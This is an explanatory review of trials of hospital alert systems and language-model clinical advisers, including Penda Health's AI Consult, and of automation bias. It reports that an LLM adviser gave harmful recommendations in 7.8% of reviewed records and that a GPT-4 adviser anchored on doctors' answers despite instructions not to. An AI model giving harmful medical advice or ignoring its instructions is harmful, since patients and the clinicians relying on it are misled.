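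Death rates may also be falling before a hospital introduces alerts. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital trusts between 2010 and 2020. In the three trusts that introduced a sepsis screening tool, the odds of death were 5–12% lower afterwards, but the reduction was significant in only two once the researchers accounted for existing trends. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts, but pooling can't remove any bias the studies share.

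### Kidney-injury alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The resulting alerts mostly flag existing injuries that staff may have overlooked. NHS England required its laboratories to have these alerts from 2015. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* cites a national report that found only half of patients with the condition received appropriate care.

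Seven out of ten non-randomised studies of automatic alerts reported better outcomes, such as faster recovery or fewer deaths, according to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*. Results from randomised trials were less favourable.

In the earliest of these trials, published by Wilson and colleagues in 2015, 1,201 patients had an alert and 1,192 received usual care. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* reports no difference after seven days in a combined measure of creatinine, dialysis and death. Doctors in the two groups requested about the same number of kidney consultations and prescribed a similar number of drugs that can harm the kidneys, which may explain why the patients' outcomes did not differ.

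A 2021 trial found higher death rates with kidney-injury alerts than with usual care in non-teaching hospitals. This is a reason to monitor deaths after introducing an alert, but it doesn't establish that kidney alerts are generally dangerous. The result concerns one type of hospital within a larger trial, and differences between subgroups often arise by chance. The increase could also be real. One conjecture is that non-teaching hospitals may have fewer kidney specialists on hand, so an alert might lead less experienced staff to give too much fluid or stop a drug the patient needs.

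*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. However, kidney injury was less likely to get worse in patients with alerts, and fewer of them later took anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Patients with alerts were also more likely to have dialysis, possibly because staff noticed more patients who needed it or treated some who didn't.

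A later analysis of the 2015 trial looked for patients who might benefit most from an alert. They tended to have slowly developing kidney injury, and they included older patients, women and people who started with low creatinine. Clinicians may be more likely to overlook a slow change, which would give an alert more chance of improving treatment. The finding needs confirmation in a new trial.

### SCREEN and CONCERN

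Two trials that randomised wards or hospital units reported fewer deaths with alerts. In SCREEN, which appeared in print in 2025, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues studied 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. Their alert used no machine learning. It appeared if a patient had at least two of these signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the nurse in charge and the medical team. The bedside nurse and a physician both had to acknowledge it, and the software guided them through an assessment and possible treatments.

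In SCREEN's *stepped-wedge* design, the alert first ran silently on every ward. The researchers then made it visible on five more wards at a time, in random order, until all the wards had visible alerts. In-hospital mortality within 90 days was 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without them. After statistical adjustment, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

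This design requires some adjustment because patients with visible alerts are admitted later on average. In SCREEN, COVID-19 was more common in the later months, and patients with it made up 11.8% of admissions with visible alerts and 5.2% of those without. If the later patients were sicker, similar death rates could hide a real benefit. But the estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model corrected for the pandemic, so SCREEN is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

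Some outcomes were worse with the alerts. After adjustment, the odds were 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher for *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that antibiotics can cause. But patients also had slightly shorter stays and were less likely to receive drugs to raise their blood pressure.

CONCERN, an American system, uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping to predict which patients will deteriorate. Nurses who are worried about patients tend to check on them more often and write more about them, sometimes before test results look alarming. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* gives the example of a white blood cell count at 2 a.m., where the timing of the test can be informative whatever the result. The software converts such patterns into a green,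 yellow or red icon on the patient list and updates it every hour. The icon is a passive alert that all the nurses and prescribers on the patient's team can see.

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in two health systems to display the CONCERN icon or not. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon. Stays were also shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely, perhaps because staff acted sooner. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

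That comparison probably overstates the benefit. Nine of the units with the icon were intensive care units, compared with 12 of those without it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for intensive care in their 36% figure, but the two death rates match the unadjusted counts in their 2024 preprint.

The preprint also counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event in the analysis. If staff unexpectedly moved a patient to intensive care and he died there a week later, his death did not count. Since the icon led to more of these transfers, it could have reduced the number of counted deaths even if it saved no one. A comparison of all deaths, regardless of what happened earlier in the stay, would be more convincing.

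### What distinguishes the alerts that helped?

These trials compared an alert with no visible alert, so they can't show which features of an alert matter. Comparing one trial with another gives only hints, because the illnesses, hospitals and patients also differed.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the results. Wong and colleagues say that version 2 of the Epic model outperforms the three-sign rule used in SCREEN, yet SCREEN was the study that reported fewer deaths. A more accurate alert should help, all else being equal, but Wong and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

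Whether an effective treatment is available may matter more. Staff who suspect sepsis can give antibiotics and fluids, and trials have tested whether alerts speed up these treatments. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. In SCREEN, 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when alerts were visible, compared with 6.8% when they were not.

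Kidney injury has many causes and no single treatment, so an alert leaves more for the doctor to work out. This could explain why kidney alerts have been less successful, but the trials did not test this. SCREEN introduced the alert and the treatment guidance together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Alerts may be best directed to someone who doesn't already know what they convey. Both CONCERN and version 1 of the Epic model drew on signs of clinicians' concern. The Epic model could warn a doctor about an infection she was already treating, whereas CONCERN could make a nurse's worry visible to a doctor who hadn't heard about it. This could plausibly explain their different results, although the trial didn't compare showing the icon to the whole team with showing it only to nurses.

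CONCERN succeeded with a passive display, and SCREEN, which required staff to acknowledge its alerts, also reported fewer deaths after adjustment. Neither trial tested the same warning in both forms, so they don't show whether passive displays work better than interruptions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's results to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but notes that TREWS and the Epic model also differed in their training data and in the support hospitals gave them.

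Wong and colleagues suggest that bedside nurses or short team meetings could separate correct alerts from false ones. In the example with 1,000 patients, suppose a nurse checks all 114 alerts, passes on 90% of the correct ones and rejects 90% of the false ones. Doctors would then receive about 24 alerts, of which 60% would be correct, but the nurse would have rejected one or two correct ones. At five minutes per alert, the checks would take nine and a half hours. Wong and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and neither did SCREEN, which sent its alerts to nurses and the medical team together.

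## Does an AI adviser do better when it speaks up unasked?

Each of the hospital alerts checked for one condition. A language model can read a clinician's whole note and comment on anything from a missing blood pressure reading to a wrong dose. Its designers have to decide whether it should comment only when the clinician asks.

AI Consult, the software used in Penda Health's primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, at first gave advice on request and later checked every visit automatically. Penda found the automatic version more useful, but nobody has compared the two in a trial. When researchers tested the automatic version against ordinary care, clinicians' notes improved but patients' health did not measurably change.

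### A button that clinicians often didn't press

Most of Penda's patients see *clinical officers*, who study for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat people of all ages for every kind of complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tools Penda has given its clinical officers. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added reminders based on decision trees to its record system. Together with other quality work, these raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the reminders covered only some common conditions.

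Version 1 of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, used a language model to cover the rest. Clinicians clicked a button and chose what they wanted feedback on, such as their notes or treatment plan. They used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow correct advice. A clinician who is confident in a wrong diagnosis also has no reason to click a button for help.

Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe advice. But in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when Penda was using version 1, and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be well under one in a thousand, so the two sets of reviewers probably had different standards for harm.

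Clinicians didn't reliably filter out the harmful recommendations. Of the 115, 67 appeared in the final notes, even though clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. But in 118 visits, clinicians fully removed a risk that had been in their first drafts.

### Checking every visit

In January 2025 Penda introduced version 2, which ran whenever a clinician typed in an important field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication) and moved to another part of the record. The software sent the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and local conditions. The model returned a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

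Green meant no concern and appeared as a tick. Yellow was a passive alert, shown as a bell that the clinician could open. Red was a pop-up that interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it but could then leave her decision unchanged. In one of Penda's examples, a red alert led a clinician to remove an antibiotic that the patient didn't need.

Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Checking each field as the clinician left it solved this, as long as she typed during the visit. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes later, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to change this routine.

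The new trigger caused a cycle of pop-ups during testing. A clinician might be halfway through her notes when a red alert appeared about an earlier field. When she clicked to acknowledge it, the software registered that she had left the notes, checked the unfinished text and could raise another red alert. The cycle ended when the engineers stopped acknowledgements from triggering a check.

Penda set the threshold for each colour by putting definitions and examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, triggered a red alert because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda relaxed the rule to avoid alert fatigue. Because the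 thresholds are written in words, Penda would need to test them again whenever it changed models.

The first design showed only red alerts, and clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case one was coming. Penda later added the green tick to show that the check had finished. It also added yellow because many useful suggestions were not serious enough for a pop-up.

To keep waits short, Penda also chose a fast model over slower ones that reason at length. Responses still slowed down when many clinicians used the software at once. Penda's staff discovered this only by watching clinicians at work, and the engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

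### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have displayed. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper total 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had seen the advice.

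In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with AI Consult and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings protect against some kinds of bias, but both organisations had an interest in a favourable result.

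The raters also saw only the records, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement would normally hide a difference between the groups rather than create one, but agreement this low shows that judgments of error depended heavily on the rater.

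Penda's follow-up calls reached about 39% of patients. Among those reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would need more than an extra hour.

The ratings also provide a check on the colours. The table shows how often the physicians found an error, grouped by the last colour the software gave (or would have given) for that part of the visit.

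| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Choice of tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

By this standard, about two in three red alerts for treatment were correct. That is far better than the sepsis alerts, largely because the raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, whereas sepsis is rare. For the choice of tests, the colours carried no useful information. A third of the visits with a green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error, so a clinician who takes the tick as approval could stop looking for mistakes that the software has missed.

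### Why showing the alerts wasn't enough

In the first month, clinicians who could see red alerts left only slightly fewer flagged problems unresolved than colleagues whose alerts were hidden. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert still in place. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the AI group, which was not a significant difference.

Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and thought most of them were good, so they tried to change how clinicians responded. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others individually. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had improved care. They also told each clinician how often her visits ended in red and how she ranked against her peers, which surprised many of them. By the end of the study, the share of visits ending in red had fallen to 20% in the AI group and was still 40% in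 the other group.

The coaching probably helped, but Penda was also making the software faster and more reliable, and clinicians were getting used to it, so the study can't separate these causes. But among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the share they left unresolved began to rise again towards the end.

Clinicians with AI Consult also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. Clinicians may partly have learned to write what the software checks for, which is useful if it prompts them to take a pulse but less useful if it only adds a sentence to the record.

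Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts has a similar drawback, because it rewards them for following the software even when it is wrong. One clinician complained that the software still gave red alerts for injections after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. A clinician worried about her ranking might switch such a patient to tablets to clear the alert.

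Two patients died during the study after the software produced red alerts. One was an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, who died early in the rollout. Several alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but alerts weren't reliably visible then, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The other was a young adult in the comparison group with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose alerts the study had hidden from the clinician. In its review, Penda judged both deaths potentially preventable and found no case in which the software's advice had caused harm.

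### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more independent trial of whether patients did better. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without version 2, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

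The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

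#### How can the raw and adjusted results disagree?

The raw figures from the Penda trial may mislead because, as in the sepsis trial SCREEN, the two groups of patients differed. In Penda, they were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic treated 2% of the AI group and 13% of the other.

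In a made-up example with two clinics, most of the AI group attends the clinic with sicker patients, and most of the other group attends the one with healthier patients.

| Treatment failures | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

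Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the combined figures make AI look worse because the AI group has more of the sicker patients. An adjusted analysis avoids this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The uneven mix of clinics probably explains at least part of the reversal in the real trial, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate. But the trial recorded only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, so the adjusted figure still depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they are not independent, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

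#### Better notes, similar outcomes

The notes were better with AI Consult. When a panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But AI Consult made no significant difference to whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic, or to how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

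One reason may be that many patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Raters in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure, which supports his point. Most of the errors that AI Consult might prevent therefore have no visible effect within two weeks. Some, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, could cause harm later, but a 14-day trial would miss it.

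The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. They estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Earlier exposure to the software may have narrowed the gap further. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, at almost the same clinics, and clinicians had been able to use version 1 the year before. Some members of the control group had probably already learned from AI Consult.

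For Penda, even a small benefit could be worth paying for. The model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the software, and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower in the AI group. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the 2025 study didn't recur.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 71.6%.

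Clinicians ignored the advice completely in 232 cases, so most of the 716 unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed at least some of it. For example, a clinician might have added a missing temperature reading but kept an unnecessary antibiotic. The pop-up could require clinicians to acknowledge a problem, but not to deal with all of it.

Some of these clinicians may have had reasons that weren't recorded, such as a patient refusing a blood test or being unable to pay for it. But such reasons are unlikely to explain hundreds of cases, and the low figure for full adherence fits what Penda saw before it began coaching. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it tested AI Consult under ordinary conditions. Whether the coaching used in the 2025 study would have improved patients' outcomes is unknown.

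### A second opinion on every draft

A study in Nigeria raises doubts about judging unrequested AI advice from notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano. Each health worker saw a patient and wrote a care plan. A language model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. The model commented unasked at the same point in every visit, without first checking whether it had anything important to add.

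A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards, the physician rated the health worker's two plans without being told which had come after the advice. Unlike in Penda's studies, the person comparing the plans had met the patient.

The health workers said the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which was not significant. The revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed medicine, but they included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

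Three academic doctors reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients, chosen mainly because the physicians had rated a plan as harmful or had seen a large change. They thought the advice had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same patients estimated the reduction at about four points, which could have been due to chance.

The academic doctors weren't necessarily wrong. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI tended to recommend more treatment. The academic doctors had more training and may have given more weight to long-term risks, while the physicians may have known that a particular patient was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. A benefit that looks large to raters using written records can look smaller to someone who has seen the patient, and Penda's error ratings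 were based entirely on written records.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose recommendations that matched the physician's decisions. With the advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't find significantly more cases of any of the three. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such support is not yet a public health priority in low- and middle-income countries.

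### Specialists and emergency departments

Experienced specialists may use an adviser differently. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system called AICare with 16 doctors, nurses and students in nephrology (kidney medicine) and obstetrics in China. AICare graphs a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and adds a short recommendation from a language model. The advice appears when the clinician opens the case, but she chooses how much of the evidence to explore.

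Participants assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five without, and treated no patients, although the paper's title calls this a "real-world user study". They reported a lower mental workload and more confidence with AICare. Accuracy was measured for only eight participants and rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Greater confidence without a demonstrated gain in accuracy is a mixed result, because a confident clinician may be less likely to seek another opinion.

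Senior clinicians examined points on the risk graph more than three times as often as junior ones. Seniors took slightly longer with AICare than without it, while juniors were about a third faster, but neither difference was significant and this part of the analysis included only three juniors. Accuracy rose among seniors and fell among juniors, but these changes were not significant either. If larger studies confirm this pattern, junior clinicians, who most need help, may be the least likely to check the AI's advice.

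Emergency departments have less time to wait for advice. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes Decision2Care, which gives a probability for each option at every step of a diagnosis. On 546 emergency admissions involving 12 diseases, it was 86.5% accurate and took a median of 2.2 seconds. Systems built on language models were 86.1–91.7% accurate but took more than 90 seconds. At Penda, advice that slow would have arrived long after the clinician had moved on.

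These results are about the software's own diagnoses. They don't show whether emergency doctors would make better decisions with its advice, or whether the advice should appear before they ask for it. The paper presents the results as a reason to run prospective trials, which would follow new patients as they arrive.

### Would the same advice work as well on request?

Comparing the two versions of Penda's tool can't show whether speaking up unasked helps, because much more changed than who started the exchange. Version 2 introduced colours, compulsory pop-ups and new instructions for the model, and Penda later added coaching. Clinicians also had an extra year's experience with the tool. Both Penda studies compared version 2 with no visible advice, so neither shows how it would have done against a version that gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button.

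The figures on use aren't comparable either. Clinicians requested advice from version 1 in 60% of visits, whereas version 2 ran automatically whether or not anyone read its comments. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits reviewed for version 1 and ignored 23% of the red alerts reviewed for version 2, but red alerts covered only the most serious problems, which clinicians are probably more willing to fix.

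Korom and colleagues attribute the low use of version 1 to clinicians having to interrupt a visit to ask for help. They also cite earlier research in which clinicians followed advice more often when it appeared automatically. Their explanation is plausible, and it fits the problem of confident clinicians who never press the button. But following advice more often helps patients only if the advice is good, and the Nigerian health workers were poor at telling which advice to follow.

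A direct test would give all clinicians the same model, instructions and coaching, then randomly assign half of them a button for requesting advice and half an automatic check. Researchers would need to count errors in every visit, including visits where nobody asked for advice. Checking the remaining visits may add many interruptions and prevent few mistakes if clinicians already use the button for their hardest cases. But if they use it mostly when they are unsure, the automatic check could catch the serious errors they make when they feel certain.

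## Does it matter whether the clinician or the AI gives an opinion first?

In two recent experiments, overall accuracy was similar whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first, but the order may still affect which mistakes clinicians make. Penda's AI Consult checked each part of the record after the clinician had filled it in, so she had already formed a view when the software commented. Other systems show their diagnosis as soon as a clinician opens the case.

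### Three ways to order the work

Suppose a man arrives breathless, with one swollen leg. He has a blood clot in his lung, but the AI suggests heart failure.

If the AI proposes a diagnosis first, the doctor reads "heart failure" before she examines the patient. She may then fall into *anchoring*, giving too much weight to the first piece of information she receives. His swollen leg seems to fit, so she never asks about last week's long flight. She may also show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) separates the resulting errors into two kinds: commission errors, in which the user accepts wrong output, and omission errors, in which she misses something because the system did not flag it.

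If the *clinician commits and the AI comments*, the doctor records "lung clot" before she sees the AI's answer. She then anchors on her own view, which helps this patient because her diagnosis is correct, but would do harm if it were wrong. She may still drop it when the AI disagrees. The AI can also anchor on her answer if it receives it with the case.

If the clinician and the AI judge separately and then compare answers, neither can influence the other's first answer. Somebody still has to settle any disagreement, and the clinician may defer to the AI at that point.

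Researchers were comparing AI-first and clinician-first arrangements before today's language models arrived. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), 44 cardiology residents and specialists read heart tracings. One group saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. The other group recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and could revise theirs, then read the AI's explanation before giving a final answer. Recording every answer lets researchers see which step changed a reader's mind.

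### How much weight do clinicians give to AI advice?

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the influence of advice directly:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. Averaging two independent and equally good estimates is sensible, so a weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of AI cancer-risk assessments in which family doctors moved about 54% of the way.

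In one experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated tumour percentages in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong estimate overturned an expert's correct one. The AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final answer as the expert's own earlier estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues call this influence anchoring, though it could also be a reasonable response to an adviser that usually helps. They also found, more worryingly, that experts relied more on the AI under a time limit, and when its advice led them to abandon a correct estimate, their final answers were further from the truth than without the limit.

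Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong advice can exaggerate automation bias. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists agreed with it in 93. But in 81 of those 93, they were also wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong, whereas 477 of the study's 5,264 assisted diagnoses went from wrong to right.

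The pathologists were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases: the 12 in which wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis, the 26 they got right with the AI, and one other. The wrong advice therefore overturned at least 31% of the correct diagnoses it contradicted. It did little damage because the AI was seldom wrong, rather than because the pathologists resisted it well.

### The trial of first and second opinions

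In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Horvitz (2025), tested whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. They studied 70 American doctors, 39 of whom were still in specialist training. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases, listing possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choosing a final diagnosis and proposing next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

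In one group, 27 doctors saw an analysis by a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, which they could revise after reading its response. In both groups, the AI could compare the two sets of answers, pointing out disagreements and criticising each diagnosis.

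Doctors averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second. Those in the second-opinion group had scored 75% before they consulted it. The difference of 3.0 percentage points between the orders had a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so a large overall advantage for the doctor-first order is unlikely, but AI first could be slightly worse or almost eight points better. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference. The AI's own answers averaged 87%, so adding a doctor did not demonstrably improve on them.

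On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). That result needs confirmation, because it was one of several comparisons and Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory. Doctors in the second-opinion group also improved on this part of the test after reading the AI's response, with scores rising in 52 cases and falling in 12.

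The groups differed in more than the order of opinions. In the second-opinion group, the AI was meant to show a comparison of the two sets of answers automatically, but it failed to do so in 10% of cases. In the other group, the comparison was optional. Six doctors in the second-opinion group also departed from the instructions, for example by leaving out their own answers.

The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them when making its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases where the AI gave the second opinion, compared with 3% where it went first. Some of its second opinions probably just repeated the doctor's. Designers could avoid this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI had finished its own analysis, but the trial did not test that arrangement.

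### Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes

Doctor-first and AI-first orders can produce the same number of correct diagnoses in different ways. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80 of 100 patients, the AI is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are then right about 72 patients, only the AI about 18, only the doctor about 8, and neither about 2. The table shows what might happen if seeing the AI's opinion first made the doctor more willing to follow it.

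| Correct diagnoses | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 72 | 72 |
| Doctor adopts the AI's correct answer | 17 of 18 | 14 of 18 |
| Doctor keeps her own correct answer | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Total | 91 | 91 |

When the AI gives its opinion first, the doctor makes six mistakes that she would have avoided alone and rejects one correct suggestion. When she gives her opinion first, she makes only three of those mistakes but rejects four correct suggestions. A hospital might still prefer that the doctor go first, because one faulty AI can lead many doctors into the same mistake.

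In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders. They asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin conditions from photographs, and 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with an AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and then revised their answer. Others answered with the suggestion in view and then reconsidered with it hidden.

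The order of the opinions did not significantly affect final accuracy in either population. For the doctors, the estimated difference was two percentage points, with an interval from nine points in one direction to five in the other.

But when a language model explained the AI's suggestions, the share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the AI gave its opinion first. The researchers classed doctors as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI did. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents the study as evidence that doctors need to think for themselves first to catch AI errors.

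The measure of deference is too crude to support that firmly. Without AI, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and each doctor saw only two or three wrong suggestions. At that accuracy, a doctor who ignored the AI would still get two such cases wrong about 78% of the time, and could be classed as deferential. Xu and colleagues also report that wrong suggestions barely reduced the doctors' accuracy, but it was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

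### What happens when the advice is deliberately wrong?

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to test whether doctors catch errors planted in ChatGPT's suggestions. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictional cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or some with serious errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected them.

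Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82% to 46%.

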